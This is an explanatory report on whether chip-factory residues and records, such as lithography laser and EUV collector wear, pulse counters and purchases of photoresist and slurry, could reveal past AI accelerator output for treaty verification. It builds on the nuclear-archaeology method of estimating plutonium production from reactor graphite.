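# Can chip factory records and residues reveal past AI chip output, as reactor graphite reveals plutonium production?

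## What makes reactor graphite a good witness, and what would a chip fab need to match it?

Nuclear archaeology uses physical samples and operating records to reconstruct past production of plutonium or enriched uranium, the key materials in nuclear weapons. Research began around 1990, as arms control specialists looked for ways to check a state's account of what it had produced. The best-tested method uses graphite, the purified carbon that fills the core of many plutonium-producing reactors. Graphite blocks stay in the core for the reactor's whole life and neutrons change them permanently, so a few dozen small samples can yield an estimate of all the plutonium the reactor ever made.

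AI chips pose a similar accounting problem. A government that signed an agreement limiting AI would want to know how many AI chips the other side already had, which depends partly on how many its factories had produced. A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. In doing so it wears out parts, uses up chemicals and fills databases. Any of these might serve as a witness, meaning an object or record from which an inspector can infer past output. A residue is a witness that is a physical change left by production, such as wear, deposits or altered isotopes. Nobody appears to have published a trial of reconstructing a real fab's output this way, so the standard for a good witness has to come from the nuclear case.

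### How graphite keeps a count

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons released by fission, the splitting of uranium-235 nuclei. A production reactor yields about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of operation, according to *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter 1993). Operators regularly replace the fuel, so the fuel in the core reflects only recent production. The graphite around the fuel, which slows the neutrons so that they cause further fissions, stays in place when the fuel is replaced.

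Some neutrons strike trace impurities in the graphite, such as boron, lithium and titanium. Neutron absorption uses up boron-10 but hardly any boron-11, so the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls as exposure increases. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) explains that the method relies on this ratio because its starting value was the natural one, whereas the amount of boron originally in a block may be unknown. Inspectors therefore need no sample from before the reactor ran.

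In simplified form, if R₀ is the natural ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 and R the ratio in the sample, then

R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ)

Here Φ is the fluence, the total number of neutrons that have crossed each square centimeter, and σ is the cross-section, a measure of how readily boron-10 absorbs them. Measuring R gives Φ. But with the textbook cross-section for slow neutrons, about 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ square centimeters, a fluence of 10²¹ leaves only about 2 percent of the original boron-10, so further exposure makes little measurable difference. Gesh therefore lists boron as an indicator for low exposures and titanium, whose isotopes change far more slowly, for intermediate and high ones.

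Estimating plutonium from fluence takes two more steps. First, a computer model of one fuel channel and the graphite around it converts the isotope ratios at each sampling point into grams of plutonium per centimeter of fuel. For a sample from BEPO, an early British experimental reactor, the result was about 0.16 grams per centimeter. A statistical fit then extends the local values to the whole core. Neutron exposure varies smoothly through graphite, so a modest number of samples is enough.

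The full-scale test took place between 1995 and 1997 at Trawsfynydd Unit II, a commercial power reactor in Wales. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) reports that researchers from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States worked from 90 samples. The operator told them how it had run and fueled the reactor but initially withheld its plutonium records. The researchers estimated lifetime plutonium production at 3.63 metric tons, with a standard error of 5.2 percent. The operator's figure was within 0.3 percent of their estimate.

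The 5.2 percent standard error is the safer guide to the method's accuracy. If errors follow the usual bell curve, a method with that standard error would come within 0.3 percent of the true figure only about one time in twenty, so either the team was somewhat lucky or its error estimate was too cautious, and one test cannot show which. An error of 5.2 percent is about 190 kilograms of plutonium, more than twenty times the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as roughly enough for one weapon.

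Graphite measurements can therefore expose large false declarations, but they are poor at finding the last few bombs' worth of plutonium. They are still very useful when the starting uncertainty is large. Wood and colleagues note that one Russian specialist published estimates of 125 and 150 metric tons for his country's weapons plutonium within a few weeks of each other. They also point out that errors partly cancel across reactors, so thirteen independent estimates, each accurate to 5 percent, would give a total accurate to about 1.4 percent. A fab with many similar machines could benefit in the same way, as long as the estimates for those machines did not all share the same error.

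### Five tests for a witness

The properties that make graphite work can be turned into tests for anything an inspector might find in a fab.

A good witness holds a cumulative record that nobody can reset to zero. Graphite mostly meets this standard, but cooling water leaked into the cores of several Russian reactors. Wood and colleagues warn that the water could have carried in fresh impurities with natural isotope ratios and so "reset the meter" in the affected zones. They suggest sampling elsewhere, or separating the new impurities from the old. A fab part that technicians replace every year has a more basic problem, since it can hold at most a year's record.

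The graphite also has to stay in place. Russian operators replaced the graphite sleeves that lined the fuel channels, so those sleeves saw only a fraction of the reactor's lifetime exposure. Inspectors can work around this because the sleeves are about a centimeter thick and the samples from the main blocks are several centimeters long. Dismantling the whole core would be worse, because although the isotopes would survive, inspectors would no longer know where each block had been, which they need to know to add up the local estimates. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* points out that a state may have dismantled the reactor before anyone asks to measure it.

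There must also be a known law connecting the witness to output. Some witnesses track output better than others, even inside one reactor. Neutrons damage reactor materials by knocking atoms out of position, but Fetter notes that this damage tracks exposure less accurately than long-lived radioactive isotopes do. When the American program examined by-products of fuel fabrication and waste processing at Hanford, the main US plutonium site, it found only a weak correlation with cumulative production. Both results are discouraging for fabs, whose most obvious witnesses are worn parts and used-up materials.

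The evidence should be hard to forge. Gesh calls the graphite method resistant to tampering because only neutron irradiation can produce the isotopic changes it measures. Boron and lithium are common contaminants, so laboratories have to clean the samples carefully, and measuring several elements reduces the uncertainty. Paper and computer files offer no comparable protection. "All records can be falsified," Fetter writes. Still, *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) begins to show how much of a reactor's history can be reconstructed from its operating records.

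Neutron exposure does worst on the last test, which is whether a witness distinguishes the product of interest from everything else the plant made. Spare neutrons in a reactor can make either plutonium or tritium, another weapons material. Fetter judges it virtually impossible to tell from the exposure which one the operator chose, a problem that arises mainly in reactors moderated by heavy water. Some residues distinguish products better. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) examines the damage that alpha particles from uranium do to PTFE, the plastic better known as Teflon. Each uranium isotope emits alpha particles that penetrate to a characteristic depth. Heat measurements on the irradiated plastic could distinguish weapons-grade from reactor-grade production, at doses corresponding to enough material for a single weapon. Damaged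 PTFE is the closest nuclear analogue to a worn part in a fab, since both are ordinary materials that nobody installed as meters.

### From blank wafer to AI accelerator

Chip production begins with a wafer start, when one blank silicon wafer, 300 millimeters across in a modern fab, enters the line. The fab then builds chips on the wafer in layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above.

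For each patterned layer, a machine first coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine called a scanner then projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer. The pattern comes from a photomask, or reticle, a plate that carries one layer of one chip design. A thin membrane called a pellicle may cover the photomask to keep particles off. Most layers need only deep ultraviolet light (DUV), mainly at a wavelength of 193 nanometers, while the finest layers on advanced chips may use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) at 13.5 nanometers. One pass of one wafer through a scanner is a wafer exposure. A finished wafer has had dozens of exposures. The number depends on the equipment as well as the design, because a fab without EUV may have to split one fine layer across several DUV exposures.

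After exposure, a chemical developer washes away part of the film. Reactive gases etch the uncovered material, other machines deposit metals and insulators, and polishing with an abrasive slurry flattens the surface for the next layer. The cycle repeats for weeks or months.

The finished wafer carries a grid of identical chips, each called a die. Test equipment probes each die to find out whether it works. The share that works is the yield, a term also used later for assembled packages. Manufacturers sort the working dies into product grades by speed, power consumption and any defective parts, a practice called binning. Many designs also carry an electronic chip identifier (ECID), a code burned into the die that can record its production lot, wafer and position on that wafer.

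A bare die must be packaged before it can be used for AI. A packaging plant joins one or more logic dies, which do the calculating, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come from separate memory fabs. The best-known process for this is CoWoS, developed by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. After a final test, the finished package is an AI accelerator, built to train or run AI models. "AI chip" usually means this package.

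The candidate witnesses arise at different points along the way:

| Step | Unit of work | Candidate witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer start | One blank wafer | Wafer purchases, production logs |
| Exposure | One pass of one wafer | Light-source wear, photoresist purchases, photomasks and pellicles, scanner vendors' service files |
| Etching, deposition, polishing | One treatment of one wafer | Gas and slurry purchases, vendors' service files for these machines |
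| All fab steps together | The whole plant's activity | Electricity and water use |
| Die testing | One die | Test logs, ECIDs |
| Packaging | One package | Packaging records, HBM deliveries |
| Final test and shipment | One accelerator | Test and shipping records |

Witnesses near the top of the table measure how much work a fab did, but not what the work was for, since the same scanner can print both phone processors and AI dies. Photomasks are an exception because each is made for one design. Witnesses further down measure something closer to AI chip output, but most of them are records, which have the weakness Fetter describes.

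The distance between the two ends can be written as a formula. Suppose a residue gave a perfect count of a fab's lifetime exposures, E. The number of accelerators A would then be

A = (E × s ÷ e) × d × y × p ÷ k

where s is the share of exposures that went to AI wafers, e the number of exposures each such wafer needs, d the number of dies per wafer, y the die yield, k the number of logic dies in an accelerator and p the packaging yield. An inspector who knew E exactly would still need all six of the others, averaged over years in which most of them changed. If die yield doubled while a process matured, output would double with no change in the number of exposures.

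Graphite has a conversion problem too, but a mild one. In calculations that Wood and colleagues cite, uncertainty about the graphite's temperature across a 400-degree Celsius range added an error of only about 3 percent. The chemical plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel recovers roughly 95 to 99 percent of it, a figure comparable to a fab's yield. Physics keeps the reactor's conversion within narrow limits, while a fab's depends on commercial choices and manufacturing skill, so inspectors would need records as well as a residue to learn much about accelerator output.

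### Why anyone would want the count

The most detailed case for counting comes from proposals for international agreements on AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition banning the largest AI training runs, those above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Inspectors would monitor the chips to enforce the ban. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, move it into a declared facility and register it.

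Monitoring declared chips is of limited use if the register omits others. One check is a material balance, which nuclear inspectors also use. The number of chips a country has should equal the number it made and imported, minus the number it exported and destroyed. If the register lists fewer chips than this total, that would suggest diversion, meaning that the country made or moved chips without declaring it. Calculating the balance requires a figure for past production.

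Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make a rough global calculation of this kind in *How to Catch a GPU*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which it could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million is traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million unaccounted for. That remainder is an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

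The bound can be no more accurate than the production figure. An error of 5 percent in 20.2 million is about a million chips, as large as the whole unexplained remainder. To notice 100,000 missing chips, an inspector would need to know the total to within half a percent, about a tenth of the standard error at Trawsfynydd. The task is easier when the total is smaller. For a country whose fabs had made one million chips, a 5 percent error would be 50,000, which is still a serious gap. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, against active concealment, inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities holding the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

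However, physical evidence can be useful even if it doesn't reveal total production. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, and presented the product to the IAEA. The plutonium contained 2.4 percent plutonium-240, but samples of the waste indicated about 2.25 percent. The agency concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms more plutonium than it had declared, though it never managed to reconstruct the full production history. Similarly, fab residues might be enough to contradict a false declaration even if they are too imprecise to show how many accelerators were made.

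### What verification proposals ask of fabs

Proposals for verifying AI agreements treat fabs mostly as places to count chips made from now on. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, which makes new chips comparatively easy to track. They propose inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to confirm that a fab has the manufacturing capacity it claims and is not producing or distributing chips without authorization. They rate this as highly feasible within a year, assuming political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, though they have low confidence in most of their feasibility estimates.

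Checking a fab's capacity does not establish its past output. A fab that can process a given number of wafers a month may have run at half capacity or made phone chips. Fetter made the same point about reactors, whose design inspectors can verify but whose operating history could still have varied widely. Scher and Thiergart expect the early stages of accounting for existing chips to be difficult, since there are millions of them and, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. They would rely on owners' declarations backed by physical inspection, and on intelligence work to look for undisclosed data centers. They also hope that the small number of companies making the chips would help.

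The draft treaty divides the problem in a similar way. Article VI puts chip production under monitoring, from the fabrication of logic and memory through testing, packaging and assembly, so that inspectors can track every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Production stops where tracking is not feasible. Existing chips fall under Article V, which has the 120-day deadline. An appendix on finding them relies mainly on past sales records, which authorities would collect from chipmakers, distributors and server companies for the previous few years. Scher and colleagues argue that even classified government programs have probably bought their chips through traceable channels. That is reasonable for a state that buys on the market, but much less reassuring for one that controls its own fabs, because it could send accelerators to a secret program without any sale.

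Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals, including the two just described, and found production tracking in six and fab inspections in three. None of their categories covers reconstructing a fab's past output. The omission is understandable if every new chip enters monitoring as it leaves the fab, because hidden chips are then a problem only when an agreement begins. A production history would be most useful at that point, but the evidence for one may not last. Under Article VI, international officials would oversee the closure or conversion of a monitored fab, after which monitoring ends. The paragraph does not require anyone to keep the fab's machines, worn parts or logs. By contrast, Russia's decommissioning plans, as Wood and colleagues described them in 2002, called for leaving the reactor cores intact, with the graphite in its original position, where anyone who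 later got permission could sample it.

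## Does the wear of lithography light sources record how many exposures were made?

A scanner's light source is the most promising place in a fab to look for a counterpart to reactor graphite. Each wafer exposure takes a roughly predictable number of light pulses, and each pulse slightly damages the parts that produce it. Manufacturers rate many of those parts in billions of pulses. An inspector could in principle measure the damage, estimate the number of pulses from it, and divide to estimate the number of wafers. But each step loses accuracy, and fabs replace most of the damaged parts within about a year.

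### How a DUV laser ages

Scanners that print at 193 nanometers get their light from an excimer laser. Its chamber holds two long electrodes in a pressurized gas, mostly neon with a little argon and fluorine. A high-voltage discharge between the electrodes makes argon and fluorine atoms pair up into argon fluoride, a molecule that exists only while energized. The molecule falls apart within billionths of a second and gives off ultraviolet light. Lasers for advanced scanners use two chambers, one to produce a weak pulse at a tightly controlled wavelength and one to amplify it. Rokitski, Rafac and colleagues, engineers at the laser maker Cymer, describe a model that fires 6,000 pulses a second at 20 millijoules each, or 120 watts.

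Each discharge erodes the electrodes a little, and the light damages the laser's optics. Most transparent materials degrade under intense 193-nanometer light, so manufacturers use calcium fluoride, which resists damage better. But Rokitski and colleagues explain that calcium clusters still form inside the crystal and its surface turns into calcium carbonate. This damage eventually limits the life of the optical modules.

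The published lifetimes depend heavily on the design. Cymer (2017), owned by the Dutch scanner manufacturer ASML, announced that a new chamber and better optical coatings had raised the service interval from 30 to 40 billion pulses. *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* reports that new electrodes extended chamber life from 60 to 70 billion pulses in a competing laser from the Japanese company Gigaphoton. Redesigning that laser's wavelength-control module extended the module's life from 60 to 110 billion pulses.

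These figures indicate when to change a part. To interpret a partly worn one, an inspector would also need the manufacturer's data on how that exact version of the part erodes between installation and replacement.

### How an EUV source ages

EUV scanners get their 13.5-nanometer light from tin plasma because no laser produces it at the power a fab needs. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) describes how ASML's source works. A droplet generator shoots molten tin droplets, each 27 micrometers wide, through a vacuum vessel at 80 meters per second. A weak laser pulse spreads each droplet into a disc about 400 micrometers across. A much stronger pulse then turns the disc into a plasma that emits EUV light, and a bowl-shaped mirror called the collector gathers the light and sends it into the scanner. The cycle repeats 50,000 times a second.

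The plasma also sprays tin, which dulls the collector mirror. Low-pressure hydrogen in the vessel protects the mirror by slowing the flying tin. Hydrogen atoms also react with tin that has already settled, forming a gas that pumps remove. The machine therefore removes much of the tin residue while it runs.

What remains is a gradual loss of reflectivity, and ASML tracks it per billion pulses. If a collector loses a fraction r of its original reflectivity with every billion pulses, then for small losses

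N = (1 − R ÷ R₀) ÷ r

where R₀ is the reflectivity when new, R the reflectivity now and N the number of pulses in billions. This looks much like the graphite calculation, but r has changed with almost every generation of the machine. Fomenkov gives three values. A fourth comes from Chen, in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a summary of an ASML conference talk, which reports a 10 percent loss after 200 billion pulses. The last column below applies the formula to a collector that has lost 5 percent.

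| Source | Loss per billion pulses | Pulses implied by a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B, 80 watts | 0.6% | 8 billion |
| NXE:3350B, 125 watts | 0.4% | 12.5 billion |
| NXE:3400B, 250 watts | 0.15% | 33 billion |
| ASML's 2021 figure | 0.05% | 100 billion |

The same loss of reflectivity can therefore result from pulse counts that differ by a factor of twelve. Wear per pulse, r, fell even as power tripled, because engineers improved the mirror's protection faster than they increased the stress on it. Boron-10's probability of absorbing a neutron is a fixed physical property, whereas r depends on how well a particular hydrogen system worked in a particular year. Unlike with graphite, an inspector would also need to know the individual mirror's starting reflectivity, R₀.

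The droplet generator provides even weaker evidence of how many exposures were made. Fomenkov reports an average life in the field of more than 700 hours, and EUV Litho, which ran the workshop where Fomenkov spoke, put the run time at 1,500 hours, up from 80 in 2013. Both figures are in hours because droplets keep flowing between exposures, and a catcher collects those the laser does not hit. A droplet 27 micrometers across weighs about 0.07 micrograms, so a stream of 50,000 a second uses around 300 grams of tin a day whether the scanner is printing or waiting. Tin consumption would show how long the source was on, which sets only a loose upper limit on exposures.

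### From pulses to wafers on a DUV scanner

An inspector who knew how many pulses a laser had fired would next need to find how many pulses one wafer exposure takes.

A scanner prints a wafer one rectangular field at a time. It does not light the whole field at once, but sweeps it past a narrow slit of light. For every point in the field to cross the full slit, the wafer has to travel the length of the field plus the width of the slit. The number of pulses per wafer exposure, P, is therefore

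P = f × (L + w) ÷ v × n

where f is the laser's repetition rate, L the field length, w the slit width, v the scan speed and n the number of fields on the wafer.

Manufacturers publish most of these values. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, the product page for a widely used DUV scanner, gives a 6 kilohertz laser, or 6,000 pulses a second. Nikon's *Products archive* lists a maximum field of 26 by 33 millimeters for a comparable machine and rates its speed at 96 fields per wafer. For a faster model, Nikon gives a scan speed of 900 millimeters a second and an output of up to 275 wafers an hour. The slit width is an assumption here, at 7 millimeters. Then

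P = 6,000 × (33 + 7) ÷ 900 × 96 = 25,600

A slit of 5 or 10 millimeters instead would change the result by 5 to 8 percent.

Cymer also reported in its announcement that busy fabs took seven to eight months to use up 30 billion pulses, which allows a rough check of the estimate. At 25,600 pulses per exposure, 30 billion pulses is 1.17 million wafer exposures, or 4,800 to 5,500 a day. A scanner rated at 275 wafers an hour could expose at most 6,600 a day, so the estimate implies that it ran at 73 to 83 percent of its limit, which is believable. If P were below about 19,000, the scanner would have had to exceed its rated speed around the clock.

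On this basis, a chamber that lasted 70 billion pulses would have served 2.7 million wafer exposures. The number of finished wafers this represents depends on how many exposures each wafer needs. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres write that a 7-nanometer logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Chinese fabs, which have no EUV scanners, must repeat the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. If the 80 steps already include these repeats, a wafer needs about 80 exposures. If they do not, exposing twelve layers four times each brings the total to 116. The chamber's 2.7 million exposures therefore correspond to between 24,000 and 34,000 wafers.

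That range assumes every step used the same kind of laser, but fabs usually print the coarser layers on older scanners with separate light sources. If only the twelve critical layers went through the most advanced DUV machines, each wafer would need 24 to 48 exposures there, and the same chamber would have served 57,000 to 114,000 wafers. An inspector would have to know which layers each machine printed.

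The number of pulses per exposure varies as well. Smaller chips can change the layout, and a layout with 127 fields per wafer raises P by about a third. Engineers may also slow the scan. Semiconductor Engineering's *Controlling speckle contrast using existing lithographic scanner knobs to understand LWR* describes an experiment in which slower scanning put more pulses into the slit, which averaged out random interference in the light and made the printed lines smoother. The laser also doesn't always run at full rate. Rokitski and colleagues varied the rate between 1,500 and 6,000 pulses a second in a test meant to cover most factory conditions.

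If the fab's exposure recipes survived, they would reduce much of this uncertainty, because they specify the field layout, scan speed and dose. But interpreting the physical evidence would then depend on the fab's own files.

### Why EUV pulses are harder to convert

The dose is the light energy that reaches each square centimeter of photoresist. A DUV laser can, within limits, raise the dose by putting more energy into each pulse instead of firing more pulses. EUV light is so scarce that the source already runs close to its maximum, so the scanner delivers a higher dose mainly by moving the wafer more slowly, which lets more pulses land on each field.

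A higher dose requires more light pulses per wafer. According to ASML (2022), one EUV model processes 180 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimeter and 160 an hour at 30, which is 20 and 22.5 seconds per wafer. At 50,000 pulses a second, the extra 2.5 seconds adds 125,000 pulses. If exposure time rises in proportion to dose and handling time stays fixed, each wafer takes about 250,000 pulses at the lower dose and 375,000 at the higher one.

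Production wafers can need far more pulses than the standard test wafer. In *Laser-produced plasma source productivity*, Hosler modeled EUV output for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries before the technology entered mass production. The standard test wafer had 96 fields at a dose of 20, while Hosler's typical product wafer had 127 fields at 40. In the model's first five days, the source fires 6.7 billion pulses and the scanner exposes 8,066 wafers, which is about 830,000 pulses per wafer. Scaling the ASML estimate to Hosler's product wafer gives around 660,000, and less efficient optics in the earlier machines may explain the difference.

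The conversion from pulses to wafers also changes as the collector ages, because a duller mirror delivers less light per pulse. In Hosler's model, the scanner exposes 1,622 wafers on the first day and 1,604 on the fifth, with nearly the same number of pulses each day. Once the collector has lost 10 percent of its reflectivity, each wafer needs about 11 percent more pulses than at the start. To correct for this, an inspector would need to know the history of the wear as well as its final amount.

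Upgrades to the light source reduce the number of pulses each wafer needs. A 250-watt source running at 50,000 pulses a second delivers 5 millijoules per pulse. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the latest commercial sources produce 60,000 pulses a second, and an ASML paper whose abstract appears on SemiWiki reports 500-watt sources at customers' sites. If both figures describe the same machines, each pulse now carries 8.3 millijoules, and a wafer needs 40 percent fewer pulses for the same dose. ASML has demonstrated 100,000 pulses a second in the laboratory.

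The number of EUV exposures per wafer is better documented. A SemiWiki account of EUV adoption gives 10 or more for 5-nanometer logic, about 20 for 3-nanometer logic and about five for memory. A single 3-nanometer wafer would therefore appear about 20 times in a total of "wafers exposed", such as the cumulative 124 million that *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) gives for ASML's EUV scanners by early 2023.

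The table below compares the conversions, assuming an EUV collector lasts 200 billion pulses. All columns after the first are estimates derived from the figures above.

| Part | Pulses per wafer exposure | Wafer exposures | Exposures per wafer | Finished wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV chamber, 70 billion pulses | 25,600 | 2.7 million | 80–116 (7 nm, DUV only) | 24,000–34,000 |
| EUV collector, dose of 30, 96 fields | 375,000 | 530,000 | 20 (3 nm, EUV layers only) | 27,000 |
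| EUV collector, dose of 40, 127 fields | 830,000 | 240,000 | 20 (3 nm, EUV layers only) | 12,000 |

Two fabs could thus have equally worn collectors even if one had made more than twice as many wafers as the other. EUV wear is still better evidence of advanced chip production than DUV wear in one respect, because fabs use EUV only for advanced chips, whereas a DUV laser may have spent years printing ordinary ones. The model of a DUV scanner doesn't establish which kind it printed either. Fedasiuk and Torres report that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has been testing a machine designed for 28-nanometer chips on 7-nanometer production.

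### Fabs replace the parts that wear

Technicians replace light-source parts on a schedule, unlike reactor graphite. At the pace Cymer describes, a laser with a 40-billion-pulse service interval would need new parts after nine to eleven months. Cymer's service method also replaces several parts in one visit to save time, so several records restart from zero on the same day and no older part remains to cover the gap. EUV collectors now last longer, typically running for well over a year before technicians swap in a clean one, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

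A removed part could still serve as evidence if someone kept it. A laser firing 30 billion pulses every seven and a half months would fire 480 billion in ten years and use up twelve sets of chambers, if each set lasted 40 billion pulses. Suppose the inspector could find all twelve sets, and the pulse count at which each was replaced varied randomly by 20 percent. The errors would partly cancel, and the estimated total number of pulses would be accurate to about 6 percent, close to the standard error at Trawsfynydd. Converting pulses into wafers would still add the much larger uncertainties described above.

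But suppliers have commercial reasons not to leave such a collection intact. Gigaphoton's *Next-Generation ArF Excimer Laser, Model GT63A* advertises a scheme for recycling laser chambers, and ASML has set up local centers to clean, refurbish and repair parts from customers' machines. Collector mirrors are also expensive enough to be worth restoring. According to *Lifetime and refurbishment of multilayer LPP collector mirrors* (2013), the German research institute Fraunhofer IOF developed ways to renew them. One method, which optiX fab (2013) lists among its techniques, strips off the whole reflective coating and applies a new one. The reflectivity of a recoated mirror can reveal only what happened since its last recoating.

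The lenses and mirrors deeper inside the scanner stay in place much longer, which makes them the closest match to graphite. Light permanently changes some of them. Fused silica, the glass in DUV lenses, slowly becomes denser under 193-nanometer pulses, by an amount that depends on the energy of the pulses as well as their number. However, Rokitski and colleagues note that the risk of damage is far higher inside the laser, where the beam is most intense, than in the optics after it. Technicians replace the parts that change most, and the remaining parts are designed to change as little as possible.

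EUV mirrors have a different difficulty. Traces of hydrocarbons in the vacuum settle on them, and the light turns these into a film of carbon. van Kampen (2016), in a presentation on the lifetime of optics, gives the growth rate as

dC/dt = σ × I(t) × N(t) × V

where C is the thickness of the film, I the intensity of the light, N the amount of contaminant on the surface, σ a measure of how readily light breaks the contaminant down and V the volume of carbon that each molecule leaves. A thick film may mean many exposures or a dirty vacuum. Carbon on a mirror has no built-in reference like the isotope ratio in graphite.

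Contamination affects the other parts too. Impure laser gas can make a chamber erode faster, and a fault in the hydrogen flow can dull a collector early.

### Pulses that made no chips

Even a perfect pulse count would give only an upper limit on production, because it would include pulses that never contributed to a product. Technicians fire the laser to calibrate it after a service. Engineers expose test wafers to set up a new process. When an inspection finds a badly printed layer, the fab can often strip off the photoresist and expose the same wafer again, so that layer takes two exposures.

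An upper limit is useful to an inspector who wants to know the most that a fab could have made. It is less useful for catching a fab that understates its output, since the fab can attribute the surplus pulses to testing. That excuse is more plausible when the fab is developing a new process, and so exposes many wafers that it never sells, than when it runs a mature production line and reports a high yield.

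### The counter and the worn part

Service schedules set in billions of pulses require the machine to count its pulses. This electronic count is far more precise than any measurement of wear, and it can continue through many changes of parts, so it can provide the cumulative record that the parts themselves cannot. But because the count is stored in a computer, the fab's staff might reset it, edit it or replace the whole control unit. The record would be safer if an equipment vendor held a separate copy, for example because it bills by the pulse.

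Inspectors can use surviving parts to help test the pulse counter. Suppose a chamber's counter reads 10 billion pulses since installation, but its electrodes have erosion typical of 30 billion. The missing 20 billion pulses would be about 780,000 wafer exposures, or 7,000 to 10,000 wafers at 7 nanometers. An inspector could notice a threefold discrepancy without an exact wear curve, although the fab might blame contaminated gas. A discrepancy of 10 or 20 percent would prove little, because wear varies so much for innocent reasons.

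Such a check covers only the period since the part was installed, usually about a year at most. If a fab edited its counter and fitted a new chamber on the same day, the chamber would have too little wear for an inspector to tell that the count was false.

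## Can purchases of photoresist, gases and polishing slurry be balanced against wafer output?

A fab cannot run without chemicals, and the companies that sell them keep separate accounts, so a record of its purchases would exist even if the fab edited its own pulse counter. An inspector could estimate wafer output by dividing a fab's total purchases of a chemical over several years by the amount one wafer needs. The purchases are fairly easy to establish, but the amount per wafer is much harder because it depends on machine settings that a fab can change without changing its chips.

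### Setting up the balance

For any one material over any period,

opening stock + purchases − closing stock − waste = wafers × layers × use per layer

The left side is the amount the fab's machines dispensed onto wafers, and the right side is the amount its output would have required.

| Term | Meaning | Who holds a record |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing stock | Containers in storage, plus liquid in tanks and pipes | The fab, and any distributor that stores material for it |
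| Purchases | Deliveries during the period | The fab, the supplier, the carrier and, for imports, customs |
| Waste | Material that never reached a wafer, such as dregs and expired bottles | The fab and its waste contractor |
| Layers | How many times each wafer receives the material | The fab's process recipes |
| Use per layer | The amount dispensed each time, including any excess | The fab's machine settings |

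The balance should count excess photoresist as used, not wasted. A coating machine drips resist onto a spinning wafer, and most of it flies off the edge. OECD's *Emission Scenario Document on Photoresist Use in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2010), a guide to estimating pollution from fabs, puts the share that stays on the wafer at 1 to 7 percent. Fabs usually send the rest for incineration. If an inspector subtracted it as waste, almost nothing would be left to divide among the wafers. The waste to subtract is the much smaller amount left in the bottle, which the guide assumes is 0.6 percent of the resist.

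The guide also shows how to calculate resist use from production. It multiplies coats per hour by the hours worked, the volume per coat and the density of the resist. For a large modern fab, 1,000 coats an hour for 24 hours at 1.5 milliliters each comes to 36 kilograms a day. Regulators use this calculation to estimate pollution from known activity, but an inspector would use it in reverse to estimate production from resist purchases.

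### How much of each material a wafer needs

The 1.5 milliliters per coat is only a default. The OECD guide gives 3 milliliters for large, less modern fabs and 5 for small, specialized ones. Older teaching slides by Peterson give about 5 milliliters for 200-millimeter wafers. Li, Lehmann and Greene (2005), in *Evaluation of photo resist coating performance of small dispense nozzle size*, tested six resists with smaller nozzles and got acceptable films with 0.4 to 0.5 milliliters of the less viscous resists and 0.9 to 1.0 of the more viscous ones. Fabs can also use less resist by wetting the wafer with solvent first.

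Published figures for photoresist use differ by a factor of about ten, and examining the chips can't show which one applies to a given fab. Two fabs can dispense very different amounts of resist and end up with equally thick films, which both later strip off.

Polishing slurry has the same problem. Iyer, Chou and colleagues (2023), most of them engineers at the equipment maker Applied Materials, put the usual flow at 200 to 300 milliliters a minute. Benner (2024), in a talk to a polishing users' group, gives 100 to 300. Assuming a polishing step lasts one minute, it uses 100 to 300 milliliters. Benner estimates that 90 percent of the supplied material never touches the wafer. Iyer and colleagues argue that changing where the slurry lands on the polishing pad could cut this waste and reduce slurry costs by 30 to 50 percent. A fab that made the change would buy much less slurry for the same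 number of wafers.

Slurry stocks are easy to overlook because much of the liquid is already in the plumbing. Benner's figures imply that the tank and supply loop for each polishing process hold 200 to 1,100 liters. At the upper end, that is enough for roughly 4,000 to 11,000 one-minute polishes.

Even a rough public figure for gas use per wafer is hard to find. *Semiconductor manufacturing wastewater challenges and the potential solutions via printed electronics*, a review article, notes that detailed data on the quantities of chemicals the industry uses are not public. The closest published link between gases and production is in *ForgetMeNot* (Basu Roy, Kanakagiri and colleagues, 2025), which presents software that estimates how much fluorinated gas escapes when a fab makes a given chip. Fabs use these gases, such as nitrogen trifluoride and carbon tetrafluoride, to etch wafers and clean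 the insides of machines. The estimates came within 5 percent of measured emissions across several facilities.

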